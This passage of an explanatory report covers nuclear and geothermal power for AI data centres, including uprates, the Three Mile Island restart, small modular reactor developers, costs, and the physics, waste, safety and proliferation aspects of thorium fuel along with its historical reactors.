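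All the added capacity is at existing plants. According to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026), Google agreed on 6 October 2026 to buy power for 20 years to support 890 MW of uprates at 11 Constellation reactors, and to buy another 2,700 MW of existing output for 15 years. Google is also supporting 96 MW of uprates in Georgia and the restart of the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which would produce over 600 MW. Walton (2026) reports in *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* that Amazon's deal for Constellation's Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland supports a 190 MW expansion.

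The table leaves out Google's purchase of up to half the output of Finland's Loviisa plant and Oracle's plan to subscribe to part of the output of Point Beach in Wisconsin. Oracle's plan needs state approval. Oracle says it would absorb about $300 million of the plant's rising costs, so it is partly a way to protect other customers from higher bills.

Uprates avoid most of the delays that new power plants face, because the reactor, the site and the grid connection already exist. Google's first is due by 2028, and the whole 890 MW before the end of 2032. Corio (2026), in *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, writes that Google's uprates and restarts should provide nearly 25% of a federal goal of 5 GW by 2030. That is at most 1.25 GW, so a few hundred megawatts of Google's total will probably arrive later. (Corio runs Google's energy purchasing.)

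Microsoft's restart of Three Mile Island brings the total for 2030 to about 2 GW, plus whatever Meta's and Amazon's uprates deliver by then. At a capacity factor of 90%, 2 GW of reactors supplies 1.8 GW on average, about 4% of the load that American data centres add between 2025 and 2030 in Berkeley Lab's reference case.

Other businesses are buying nuclear power too. Walmart has agreed to buy 176 MW from Constellation's Dresden plant, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*. The contracts Constellation described in that update start between 2029 and 2032, so even a reactor that is already running may not be able to serve a new customer for several years.

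### The direct connection at Susquehanna

A data centre might get power sooner by connecting directly to a nuclear plant. This is called "behind the meter", because the electricity reaches the data centre without passing through the meter that measures the plant's deliveries to the grid. The data centre may avoid the wait for a large grid connection and the charges for using the grid's lines.

In 2024 Talen Energy sold Amazon a 960 MW data centre campus beside its Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, along with a long-term supply of power, as World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership* reports. The rules already allowed 300 MW to flow directly to the campus. PJM, Talen and the local utility asked FERC, the federal regulator, to raise the limit to 480 MW.

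Other utilities objected. When a reactor stops for refuelling, which happens every couple of years, or shuts down unexpectedly, the data centre may need power from the grid. If the data centre doesn't pay for the lines, other customers have to. The utilities AEP and Exelon estimated that the arrangement could shift up to $140 million a year onto those customers. FERC rejected the request in November 2024. Pendleton and Schuessler write that FERC found too little protection for ratepayers against unfair cost shifts. The ruling was about the terms of one agreement and didn't ban direct connections.

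Amazon and Talen signed a new deal in June 2025 that gives Amazon up to 1.9 GW until 2042, but the power travels over the public grid, and deliveries won't reach the full amount until 2032. Amazon gets about twice as much power as the original campus needed and can use it at other sites. The deal adds no generation to PJM, which is already short of capacity.

### Reopening Three Mile Island

In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island. Constellation called the deal its largest power purchase agreement to date. The plant's partial meltdown in 1979 happened in the other reactor, and this one ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money. Constellation plans to spend about $1.6 billion to restart it, with the help of a $1 billion federal loan, and has renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center.

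The Crane restart has completed several of its main regulatory steps. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports that in June 2026 FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of grid connection rights to Crane from a plant in Philadelphia. In September the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, completed its environmental review and found no significant impact. Constellation had also asked the NRC for an exemption and three changes to the plant's licence. The company says the work is ahead of schedule and the reactor will return 835 MW to the grid in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

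The licence would expire in April 2034, but a 20-year contract that begins in 2027 runs to 2047. Constellation has said it will seek to extend the licence to 2054.

Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* puts the three American restarts at 2.25 GW in total. The two for Microsoft and Google account for about 1.4 GW. The third, Palisades in Michigan, has contracts with rural electricity cooperatives, so it isn't really a data centre project. Most other closed American reactors can't restart because their owners have already dismantled too much.

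### From a design to a running reactor

Anything much beyond 3 GW has to come from new reactors. Pendleton and Schuessler put the traditional time from first plans to operation at 10 to 15 years. The usual steps are these:

1. **Design.** The developer chooses a fuel and a coolant, and has to show that the reactor will stay safe if equipment fails. This is hard partly because the fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, at first around 6% of full power.
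2. **Construction permit.** The NRC reviews the site and a preliminary design, then allows the developer to build the parts that matter for nuclear safety. Work on other buildings can start earlier.
3. **Fuel supply.** Ordinary reactors use uranium with up to 5% of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Many of the new designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which has 5% to 20%. It lets a small core run for longer, but few plants in the world can make it.
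4. **Construction.** The developer hires a main contractor, orders large components and builds the plant. It can arrange the fuel at the same time.
5. **Operating licence.** The NRC reviews the final design and checks what the developer has built. Operators can then load fuel, start a chain reaction and raise the power in stages.

A developer can also apply for a combined licence, which covers construction and operation, before building starts.

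Test reactors can take a faster route, with authorisation from the Department of Energy instead of the NRC. In August 2025 the department picked 11 projects for a pilot programme and aimed for at least three to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. Four met the deadline, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026), and a fifth reached criticality by early August.

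That is fast for an industry known for delays. But at least one of the reactors, built by the Texas company Aalo Atomics, reached only zero-power criticality, meaning the chain reaction ran but produced almost no heat. Such a test checks the physics of the core, the fuel loading and the controls, but not the turbine, the cooling at full power or whether the materials will last for years.

### Where five companies stand

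All five companies in the table plan to use uranium rather than thorium. The dates are the companies' own targets.

| Company | Reactor | Data centre customer | Progress by December 2026 | Promised dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TerraPower | 345 MW, cooled by liquid sodium | Meta, up to 2.8 GW | Has a construction permit; construction began in April | First plant in 2031; Meta's from 2032 |
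| Kairos | 50 MW for the first power plant, cooled by molten salt | Google, 500 MW | Has construction permits | 50 MW in 2030; 500 MW by 2035 |
| X-energy | 80 MW, cooled by helium gas | Amazon, 320 MW at first | Completing design and licensing | Construction for Amazon starts by 2030; over 5 GW by 2039 |
| Oklo | 75 MW, cooled by liquid metal | Meta, 1.2 GW | Has run a test reactor; has contracts for some of its fuel | Meta's full 1.2 GW by 2034 |
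| Aalo | 10 MW, cooled by liquid sodium | Crusoe | Has run a zero-power test reactor | 10 MW in 2027 |

**TerraPower**, which Bill Gates co-founded, is building its first plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The plant will store heat in tanks of molten salt, so it can produce extra electricity when demand is high. Its construction permit was the first the NRC had issued for a commercial reactor not cooled by ordinary water, according to the engineering firm Bechtel.

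Bechtel was the main contractor until September 2026, when it left the project after failing to agree with TerraPower on terms for the next phase (Meadows, 2026, *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo*). TerraPower had not named a replacement by 13 October, and the town's plans to house up to 1,600 workers were on hold. Bechtel is staying to finish a sodium test facility, and other contractors are continuing the site work (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*). TerraPower still expects to put the plant into service in 2031 (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*). The original target was 2028, but in 2022 the company announced a delay of at least two years because it could no longer rely on Russia for HALEU.

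Meta's first two TerraPower reactors, which don't include Kemmerer, could deliver power as early as 2032, and Meta has rights to the output of six more by 2035. If the first two take as long to build as Kemmerer, about five years, TerraPower will have to start building them in 2027 to meet the 2032 date, long before it has run Kemmerer. Any fault that shows up only in operation could then affect several reactors at once.

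**Kairos** uses solid fuel, and molten salt only to carry heat. It is working up to commercial size through a series of reactors, starting with a small test unit called Hermes. The next, Hermes 2, will send up to 50 MW to the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility that serves Google's data centres in Tennessee and Alabama. Building in steps should expose mistakes while they are still cheap to fix, but it leaves only five years to go from 50 MW to 500 MW.

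**X-energy** has raised $700 million since 2024 from Amazon and others. Amazon's first site, near Richland in Washington State, would start with four reactors and could grow to almost 1 GW. X-energy plans to build a plant in Texas first, for the chemical company Dow, and applied for a permit in 2025. Construction at Richland may not begin until 2030, so Amazon is unlikely to get much electricity from the site before the mid-2030s.

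**Oklo** would need 16 reactors to supply Meta's 1.2 GW campus in Ohio. In November 2026 it signed contracts for enough HALEU to run up to five reactors for several years, with deliveries from 2029 (Oklo, 2026). Five reactors would produce 375 MW, less than a third of the campus's planned output, and some of the fuel is for other sites. The supplier, Centrus Energy, still has to add enrichment capacity, and Oklo will pay for part of its order in advance to help fund this. Meta has paid Oklo for electricity before any reactor exists, which makes the deal firmer than most.

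The test reactor that Oklo started in Lockhart, Texas, is for developing isotope production, so it provides little evidence about the power plant. It was the fifth reactor in the federal programme to reach criticality, according to *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (Patel, 2026).

**Aalo** has the earliest target date for powering a data centre, 2027. It built its test reactor in less than eight months and has begun work on a 10 MW unit at Idaho National Laboratory for a data centre there. Patel (2026) reports in *Aalo, Crusoe Plan 2027 INL Demonstration* that its partner is the developer Crusoe. The reactor uses low-enriched uranium, so it should avoid the HALEU shortage, but a 1 GW data centre would need 100 of these units.

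If Kairos and Aalo meet their schedules, they will together produce 60 MW by the end of 2030. Oklo also hopes to have its first 75 MW reactor running in Idaho by then, which would bring the total to 135 MW. The cluster of 100,000 chips described at the start needs 293 MW.

### What Vogtle and the Utah project cost

The United States has recently finished two large reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The plant's owners expected them to open in 2016 and 2017 and cost about $14 billion. They entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, seven years late, and cost about $35 billion including financing. Construction began before the detailed design was complete, suppliers delivered faulty components, and the reactors' designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt partway through.

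NuScale, an American reactor company, was supposed to show that small reactors could avoid this. It planned to build six 77 MW reactors in Idaho for a Utah-based group of mostly small public utilities. The estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion before construction began. The target electricity price rose from 5.8 to 8.9 cents per kWh, even with a federal subsidy of about 3 cents. Too few utilities signed up, and the partners cancelled the project in November 2023.

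| Project | Capacity | Cost | Cost per kW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three Mile Island restart (planned) | 835 MW | $1.6 billion | $1,900 |
| Constellation's uprates for Google (planned) | 890 MW | Over $4.3 billion | $4,800 |
| Vogtle's two new reactors (actual) | 2,200 MW | About $35 billion | $16,000 |
| NuScale's Utah project (last estimate) | 462 MW | $9.3 billion | $20,000 |

Data centre developers could probably afford even Vogtle's electricity. If the plant's owners need 8% of the construction cost each year to repay investors, each kilowatt of capacity costs about $1,280 a year. At a capacity factor of 90%, that kilowatt produces 7,884 kWh a year, so capital adds 16 cents to the cost of each kWh. Fuel and staff add roughly 3 cents. The total of 19 cents is about what on-site gas power costs, which some developers are already willing to pay.

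The utilities in the Utah project could buy cheaper power elsewhere, and their customers would have noticed the higher price. So the cancellation is weak evidence that technology companies would refuse to pay 9 or even 12 cents. It is better evidence that early cost estimates for small reactors are unreliable, since the project's estimate rose 75% before construction began.

Delay is a bigger problem for a data centre than price. A company that had planned to open a 1 GW site powered by Vogtle's reactors would have needed another source of power for seven years, and its chips would probably have been obsolete before the reactors started.

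### Can factories make reactors cheaper?

A small modular reactor (SMR) produces up to about 300 MW and is meant to be built largely in a factory. Advocates argue that large reactors are expensive because each one is a construction project, with thousands of workers doing unfamiliar jobs on an open site. In a factory, the same workers could make the same parts repeatedly. Aalo is moving into a million-square-foot factory and says assembly-line methods will let it mass-produce its reactors.

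Faster construction also saves interest. If a developer borrows at 8% and spends the money evenly over ten years, interest adds about 50% to the cost by opening day. Over three years it adds only 12%.

The main drawback of small reactors is that they lose economies of scale. A reactor with a tenth of the output needs more than a tenth of the steel, concrete, guards and paperwork. A rule of thumb from chemical engineering is that a plant's cost rises with its size to the power of 0.6. By this rule, a 100 MW reactor would cost about 25% as much as a 1,000 MW one (0.1^0.6), or 2.5 times as much per kilowatt.

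Factory production has to make up that difference. Economists often describe learning as a fixed percentage cut in cost each time the number built doubles:

cost of the nth reactor = cost of the first × (1 − cut per doubling)^(log₂ n)

The small reactor has to become 60% cheaper to match the large one. If the cost falls by 20% with each doubling of the number built, the 18th reactor will be cheap enough, but if it falls by 10%, it will take more than 400. Eighteen reactors of 100 MW would total 1.8 GW, well within what technology companies have already discussed, while 400 would total 40 GW. The argument therefore depends heavily on the learning rate, which nobody can measure until a factory has built at least a few reactors.

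Reactors in the United States became more expensive as the country built more of them in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because safety rules and designs kept changing. South Korea's became cheaper as it repeated a few standard designs. SMR companies have in mind something closer to South Korea's approach, but the five companies in the table have five different designs, and experience with one does little to lower the cost of another.

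Factories also need orders before they can cut costs, but customers would rather wait until costs fall. Pendleton and Schuessler find that technology companies have not provided the financial backing needed to create an "order book" for a fleet of new reactors. Microsoft has no SMR partnership, and said in 2024 that it didn't intend to own power plants.

Green (2026), in *Will data centres go nuclear?*, goes further and argues that nuclear power is no solution for data centres. Green says that no SMRs exist if the term requires factory production in series. If all small reactors count, two are operating and five are under construction, with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW. The IEA expects the world to add an average of 2.2 GW of renewable capacity every day from 2026 to 2031. Comparing capacities overstates the contribution of renewables, which have much lower capacity factors than reactors.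 Green's point about scale still holds after adjusting for this, because matching the reactors' annual output would take about two days of renewable additions rather than one.

Green also cites Langabeer and Ramana, who calculated in a July 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Amazon's and Google's nuclear commitments were a fraction of 1% of what the companies spend on data centres each year. Langabeer and Ramana regard the announcements as greenwashing. Google has since signed a contract that supports over $4.3 billion of spending on uprates, so its commitment is no longer so small. But the contract is for old reactors with a long operating record, which fits the sceptics' view that technology companies are unwilling to take much risk on new ones.

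### Why 45 GW of agreements may produce far fewer reactors

The IEA counts 45 GW of conditional agreements between data centre operators and SMR projects, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024. Under a conditional agreement, the customer has to buy the electricity only if the project meets conditions such as getting a licence or keeping to an agreed price. Signing one costs the customer little and may help the developer raise money.

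The IEA expects developers to build much less. In its 2025 base case, as Green reports, the world adds 20 GW of nuclear capacity for data centres by 2035, over 80% of it SMRs in the United States and China. New nuclear plants would supply almost none of the growth in data centres' electricity use before 2030. Through 2035, nuclear would make up 6% of the 320 GW of new capacity for data centres, and renewables nearly two-thirds.

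So the forecast includes 16 GW or a little more of SMRs, about a third of the 45 GW. Part of the gap exists because several agreements run well past 2035. X-energy and Amazon's plans extend to 2039, and a non-binding agreement for 12 GW that Oklo signed in 2024 with the data centre company Switch runs to 2044. The rest of the gap comes from projects that the IEA expects to be late or never built.

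The IEA also has little reason to raise its forecast, though it might give a higher number now because the forecast is older than the 45 GW figure. The number of agreements has grown much faster than the number of reactors under construction. Even 16 GW would take 160 reactors of 100 MW, or 53 of 300 MW. If the first started operating in 2030, developers would have to finish between 9 and 27 a year to reach 16 GW by the end of 2035. Seven small reactors are now operating or under construction worldwide.

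The American partnerships would provide about 6 GW by the mid-2030s if they all delivered on time. But if the new reactors were as late as Vogtle, Meta's first two from TerraPower would arrive in 2039.

### Heat from deep rock

Enhanced geothermal power could supply firm electricity sooner. An ordinary geothermal plant needs hot rock that already has water flowing through it, which is rare. To build an enhanced plant, engineers drill into hot, dry rock, crack it with water under high pressure and drill a second well nearby. They pump cold water down one well, and it comes up the other hot enough to drive a turbine. Most of the methods come from shale gas drilling, so the equipment and skilled workers already exist.

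Google has bought power from a 3.5 MW geothermal pilot plant in Nevada since 2023. Fervo Energy, which built the plant, planned to open the first 100 MW of another in Utah in 2026 and expand it to 500 MW by 2028. Those 500 MW would be more than three times what Kairos, Aalo and Oklo hope to have running by the end of 2030. Geothermal developers can also learn faster than reactor developers, because drilling a well takes weeks and building a reactor takes years.

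However, hot rock lies close enough to the surface mainly in the western United States, far from the crowded grids of Virginia and Ohio. The plants still need grid connections, and pumping water into deep rock can set off small earthquakes. No enhanced plant of this size has run long enough to show how quickly the rock cools. If it cools fast, the owner will have to keep drilling new wells to maintain output.

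## How does thorium work as a fuel, and what have thorium reactors shown?

Thorium's advocates say it is more plentiful than uranium, leaves less dangerous waste, makes reactors safer and is useless for bombs. Each claim is partly true, but the safety claim is mostly about molten salt reactors, which can also run on uranium. The best evidence that thorium can breed its own fuel comes from a power station that closed in 1982.

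### From thorium to uranium-233

When a neutron hits a fissile nucleus, the nucleus usually splits, giving off heat and two or three new neutrons that can split others. A fertile nucleus usually absorbs the neutron and becomes heavier, and the result may be fissile. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of fissile uranium-235. (The number counts the protons and neutrons in the nucleus.) Natural thorium is almost pure thorium-232, which is fertile. It becomes fuel in three steps:

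1. Thorium-232 absorbs a neutron and becomes thorium-233.
2. Thorium-233 decays to protactinium-233, with a half-life of about 22 minutes.
3. Protactinium-233 decays to uranium-233, with a half-life of about 27 days.

Uranium-233 is fissile. Its own half-life is about 160,000 years, so very little of it decays before a neutron hits it.

The first step needs a neutron, and mined thorium cannot start a chain reaction alone because it has no fissile material to supply one, as the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a body of mostly wealthy countries, explains in *Introduction of Thorium in the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2015). A thorium reactor therefore starts on enriched uranium, plutonium, or uranium-233 from another reactor. This starter fuel produces all the power at first, and uranium-233 made from the thorium produces a growing share as it builds up.

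Ordinary reactors do something similar with uranium-238, which makes up most of their fuel. It absorbs a neutron and decays to neptunium-239, which has a half-life of only 2.35 days, and then to plutonium-239.

### The 27-day wait

Protactinium's longer half-life causes trouble. The share left after a given time is:

share left = 0.5^(days ÷ 27)

Half of the protactinium is left after 27 days, 10% after 90 days, and less than 0.01% after a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, therefore recommends leaving used thorium fuel for at least a year before separating the uranium (IAEA's *Thorium fuel cycle* (2005)).

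During those weeks, the protactinium is exposed to neutrons in the reactor. If a nucleus absorbs one, it becomes protactinium-234 and then uranium-234, which is not fissile. The reactor has then used two neutrons, one to make the protactinium and one to convert it, without producing any fuel. Designers can reduce this loss by exposing the thorium to fewer neutrons at a time, which requires more thorium, or by removing the protactinium from the reactor until it has decayed.

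### Why uranium-233 can breed with slow neutrons

A reactor's conversion ratio is the amount of fissile material it makes divided by the amount it uses. A reactor with a ratio of 1 or more is called a breeder. Today's most common reactors have ratios of 0.5 to 0.6.

Whether breeding is possible depends on how many neutrons fissile nuclei release for each one they absorb. Some nuclei absorb a neutron without splitting, which engineers call capture, so the number is lower than the neutrons released per fission:

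neutrons released per neutron absorbed = neutrons per fission ÷ (1 + captures per fission)

The table uses the IAEA's values for slow neutrons, which most power reactors rely on.

| Fissile material | Neutrons per fission | Captures per fission | Neutrons released per neutron absorbed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium-233 | 2.48 | 0.096 | 2.26 |
| Uranium-235 | 2.43 | 0.171 | 2.08 |
| Plutonium-239 | 2.87 | 0.504 | 1.91 |

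For every 100 neutrons it absorbs in a reactor, uranium-233 releases 226. The reactor needs 100 to keep the chain reaction going and another 100 to turn thorium into replacement fuel. That leaves 26 to cover the neutrons that escape or are absorbed by steel, coolant, control rods and waste products. Plutonium-239 releases the most neutrons per fission, but a third of the nuclei that absorb a slow neutron don't split, so it releases only 191 for every 100 absorbed. That is less than the 200 needed, even if the reactor wastes none. Uranium-235 releases 208, leaving only 8 spare, which is too few for a practical reactor, and no reactor can breed more uranium-235.

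Even small losses of protactinium quickly reduce the number of spare neutrons. If 3% of the protactinium captures a neutron, the reactor has to convert 103 thorium nuclei to get 100 of uranium-233. The extra conversions take 3 neutrons and the protactinium absorbs another 3, so the spare neutrons fall from 26 to 20.

Plutonium breeds much better with fast neutrons, so a uranium reactor can breed if it has no water or graphite to slow neutrons down. Thorium's one unique ability is breeding with slow neutrons, and it offers little advantage in a fast reactor. *Thorium*, by the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade body, notes that fast neutrons split thorium-232 only a tenth as well as uranium-238, and that the world has a huge unused stock of uranium-238.

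### Solid fuel and molten salt

Most thorium reactors have used solid fuel, usually thorium oxide mixed with an oxide of uranium or plutonium. Thorium oxide melts at about 3,350°C, compared with 2,800°C for uranium oxide. It also conducts heat better than uranium oxide and releases about a tenth as much radioactive gas into the fuel rod.

The same toughness makes the fuel hard to recycle. Used uranium fuel dissolves in nitric acid, but thorium oxide also needs hydrofluoric acid, which corrodes the steel equipment. American plants recovered about 1.5 tonnes of uranium-233 from roughly 900 tonnes of thorium fuel this way, but nobody has done it on an industrial scale. An operator can avoid recycling by leaving the fuel in the reactor and burning the uranium-233 where it forms. This still saves some uranium, but the reactor then always needs more fissile material from outside.

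In a molten salt reactor with liquid fuel, the thorium and uranium are part of the coolant. A typical salt combines lithium and beryllium fluorides with a smaller amount of thorium and uranium fluorides. It flows through channels in a block of graphite, which slows the neutrons, and the chain reaction heats it to 600–700°C. The salt then passes through a heat exchanger, where a second stream of salt takes the heat away to a turbine, and returns to the core. (The lithium has to be almost pure lithium-7, because the other natural form absorbs too many neutrons.)

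Liquid fuel suits thorium because operators can treat it and add more while the reactor runs. Krypton and xenon, gases that form when nuclei split and that absorb neutrons, can bubble out of the salt. A chemical plant beside the reactor could also remove protactinium, let it decay into uranium-233 and return the uranium to the salt.

None of this requires thorium. *Can They Compete?* (2024), a study of reactor costs in Europe, traces molten salt reactors back to American research on nuclear-powered aircraft in the 1950s and lists uranium, plutonium and thorium as possible fuels. Some designs, like Kairos's, don't dissolve the fuel in the salt.

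Operators also have to control the salt's chemistry closely. If the salt takes electrons from metals too readily, it corrodes the pipes. If it gives up electrons too readily, uranium and thorium can turn into solid metal and clog the fuel channels, according to *Charge-Dependent Coordination and Redox Energetics of Actinide Fluoride Complexes in Molten Salts* (2026). The paper also describes gaps in basic data. X-ray measurements have found 6 to 10 fluorine atoms around each thorium atom, depending on the salt, but there is very little direct data for one of the two main forms of uranium in such a reactor.

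### Does it matter that thorium is plentiful?

Thorium is three to four times as common as uranium in the Earth's crust. Known and estimated resources come to about 6.4 million tonnes, with India, Brazil, Australia and the United States holding the most. These figures are rough because hardly anyone looks for thorium. Miners mostly find it in monazite, which they mine for rare earth metals, and extracting thorium for its own sake is currently unprofitable.

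However, uranium isn't scarce enough for this to matter much yet. NEA data show that known uranium resources have mostly risen since the 1960s, even though reactors used about 3 million tonnes over that time. Fuel accounts for 10% to 20% of the cost of nuclear electricity, and at 2013 prices raw uranium was about half of that. So even free thorium would cut the cost by no more than about 10%, and making thorium fuel is likely to be more expensive than making uranium fuel.

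The claim that thorium could last for thousands of years depends on breeding. An ordinary 1 GW reactor needs about 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year but splits only about one tonne of heavy atoms. A thorium breeder could get the same energy from roughly one tonne of thorium, but a fast breeder could do about the same with uranium.

A popular claim is that China has enough thorium for 20,000 years. 愛傳媒's *大陸發展下一代核電 全球首座釷基熔鹽實驗堆 2035年前拚百MW示範發電* (2026) calls this a theoretical estimate and gives China's proven resources as about 286,000 tonnes. At one tonne per gigawatt-year, that would run 14 GW of power plants for 20,000 years. China uses more than 10,000 TWh of electricity a year, an average of over 1,100 GW, which the same thorium could supply for about 250 years. Both figures assume perfect breeding and recycling, which no thorium reactor has achieved.

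### Is the waste less dangerous?

Nuclear waste has two main parts. The first is fission products, the fragments of split nuclei. A reactor makes about the same amount of them per unit of heat whichever fuel it uses, and most of their radioactivity is gone after a few centuries. The second is heavy elements that form when nuclei absorb neutrons without splitting, and some of these stay dangerous for far longer.

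Thorium fuel produces less of several heavy elements, because thorium-232 must absorb several more neutrons than uranium-238 to become plutonium. Used fuel from a pure thorium and uranium-233 cycle contains about one-thirtieth as much neptunium-237 as fuel from the uranium-plutonium cycle, and almost no americium or curium. But thorium adds some long-lived substances, including protactinium-231, which has a half-life of about 33,000 years. From about 10,000 to one million years after use, thorium waste would be more toxic if swallowed than ordinary nuclear waste, mainly because of uranium-234 and the radium it decays into.

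In 2005, the IAEA listed low-toxicity waste among thorium's benefits but warned about these substances. Ten years later, the NEA judged the long-term toxicity of the two kinds of waste to be "comparable". I find the NEA's judgement more convincing because it also accounts for the decades in which thorium reactors would still need uranium or plutonium as starter fuel and produce the usual waste from it.

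Toxicity isn't the main difficulty in burying waste either, because the heavy elements barely move through rock where there is little oxygen. In many safety studies, the greater concern is long-lived fission products that dissolve and travel in groundwater, and thorium produces about as many of those as uranium does. Thorium has a smaller advantage in storage, since thorium oxide, unlike uranium oxide, can't react further with air and swell.

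### Is a thorium reactor safer?

A pressurised water reactor keeps its water liquid at about 300°C by holding it at around 150 times atmospheric pressure. A broken pipe can release the water as steam and leave the fuel without cooling. Fluoride salt boils at around 1,400°C, so a molten salt reactor can run hundreds of degrees below that at close to atmospheric pressure.

Many designs, including China's test reactor, also have a freeze plug, which is a plug of salt kept solid by cooling in a pipe at the bottom of the reactor. If the power fails or the salt gets too hot, the plug melts and the fuel drains, without pumps or operators, into a tank where the chain reaction stops.

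The drained salt keeps giving off heat, though, starting at about 6% of full power. For a 2 MW test reactor that is 120 kW, about as much as a rack of AI servers. A 1 GW power plant producing 2,500 MW of heat would start with 150 MW in its drain tank. Liquid fuel also carries radioactive material into pumps and heat exchangers, which makes repairs harder.

These features all come from the salt. Thorium itself makes the reactor harder to control. A small share of neutrons appears seconds after a fission, and this delay gives control systems time to react. The share is 0.69% for uranium-235 but only 0.31% for uranium-233, so power can change faster. In a molten salt reactor, some of these delayed neutrons also appear outside the core, where they don't help with control. Engineers can design for this, and existing reactors already burn plenty of plutonium, which has an even lower share. However,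 the safety case has to account for it.

### Uranium-233 can go into a bomb

In 1944, the physicist Eugene Wigner proposed making uranium-233 from thorium for use in atomic bombs. A bare sphere of uranium-233 can sustain a chain reaction at 16 kg, compared with 48 kg for uranium-235 and 11 kg for weapons-grade plutonium. The NEA says a bomb would need 5 to 15 kg, depending on its design. The United States tested a bomb containing uranium-233 in 1955.

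The argument that thorium is safe from misuse rests on uranium-232, which forms alongside uranium-233 and is hard to separate from it. Uranium-232 has a half-life of about 70 years, and one of its decay products, thallium-208, gives off very penetrating gamma rays. Recycled thorium fuel could contain about 65 parts per million of uranium-232, about 30,000 times as much as ordinary used fuel. The gamma rays endanger anyone who handles the material, can damage a bomb's electronics and make stolen material easier to detect. The World Nuclear Association therefore calls used thorium fuel a poor source for an illicit bomb.

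The same radiation makes legitimate recycling expensive. Workers can handle fresh plutonium fuel through gloves in a sealed box, but recycled thorium fuel needs remote-controlled machines behind thick shielding.

The protection that gamma radiation provides also varies. Freshly purified uranium-233 gives off little gamma radiation until the decay products of the uranium-232 in it build up. Russian experiments kept uranium-232 to 11 parts per million or less by choosing where to place the thorium in the reactor.

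Separated protactinium is a bigger concern. Protactinium removed from the reactor early can decay away from the neutrons that make more uranium-232, so the resulting uranium-233 can be much purer. If a 1 GW breeder makes about a tonne of uranium-233 a year, it will hold roughly 100 kg of protactinium at any time, because each nucleus lasts 39 days on average. Ten kilograms of separated protactinium becomes 9 kg of uranium-233 in 90 days, which could be enough for a bomb. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the separation equipment most closely, though it would also improve breeding in a molten salt reactor.

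Designers can leave the protactinium in the salt and accept the lost neutrons. They can also mix in uranium-238, which makes the uranium-233 useless for weapons unless someone enriches it, but this slightly reduces breeding and produces some plutonium. An international study of 1978–80 concluded that thorium cycles using uranium enriched to less than 20% present about the same technical obstacles to military use as the uranium-plutonium cycle.

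### What the old reactors showed

Engineers ran reactors on thorium, or on uranium made from it, for more than twenty years. The table lists separately what they learned and why they stopped.

| Reactor | Size | Years | Technical result | Why it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, Tennessee | About 8 MW of heat | 1965–69 | Liquid fuel works at 650°C; ran on uranium-233 | Experiment finished; government preferred another breeder |
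| Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania | 40 MW | 1967–74 | Ran for the equivalent of 1,349 days at full power | Demonstration finished |
| Fort St Vrain, Colorado | 330 MW | 1976–89 | Fuel lasted well; used almost 25 tonnes of thorium | Breakdowns and water leaks made it too costly |
| AVR, Germany | 15 MW | 1967–88 | Ran on about 100,000 thorium fuel balls | Experiment ended as German support for nuclear power fell |
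| THTR, Germany | 300 MW | 1983–89 | Took the ball design to commercial size | Technical faults and a dispute over costs |
| Shippingport, Pennsylvania | 60 MW | 1977–82 | Bred slightly more fuel than it used | Planned run finished |

Thorium advocates cite the Tennessee experiment, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, more than any other. It showed that graphite and fluoride salt can work together for years and that operators can remove krypton and xenon from a running reactor. It used uranium-235, uranium-233 and some plutonium, and it did not breed fuel. The fuel salt contained zirconium rather than thorium, although the IAEA calls the experiment thorium-based and lists thorium as an ingredient of its salt. The uranium-233 came from thorium in other reactors. Inspectors later found shallow cracks in the metal that had touched the salt and traced them to tellurium, a fission product.

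Oak Ridge then designed a 1 GW breeder that would have held 68 tonnes of thorium and 1.5 tonnes of uranium-233. Its conversion ratio was 1.06, meaning it would have produced 1.06 tonnes of uranium-233 for every tonne it used. If it used about a tonne a year, it would have gained 60 kg a year and taken about 25 years to collect the starter fuel for a second reactor. The United States funded sodium-cooled fast breeders instead, and nobody built the Oak Ridge design.

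The Shippingport reactor is the only direct proof that a thorium power reactor can breed. Its fuel had movable "seed" sections rich in uranium-233, surrounded by thorium "blankets". Operators controlled the power by moving the seeds, because ordinary control rods would have wasted neutrons. After the core had run for five years and generated 2.1 TWh of electricity, inspectors found that it held 1.39% more fissile material than at the start. The result is well established, but the gain was small and nobody recycled the fuel to complete the cycle. The NEA considers such a complicated core unrealistic for a commercial plant.

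The four gas-cooled reactors used fuel particles about the size of a grain of sand, coated with layers of carbon and, in some reactors, silicon carbide to hold in the fission products. At Peach Bottom and Fort St Vrain the particles sat in graphite blocks, and in Germany they were packed into tennis-ball-sized graphite balls. The fuel generally performed well. Fort St Vrain's main trouble was water leaking into the reactor from the machines that circulated its helium, a problem unrelated to thorium. These closures are therefore poor evidence against thorium fuel, but they don't show that it is economical either.

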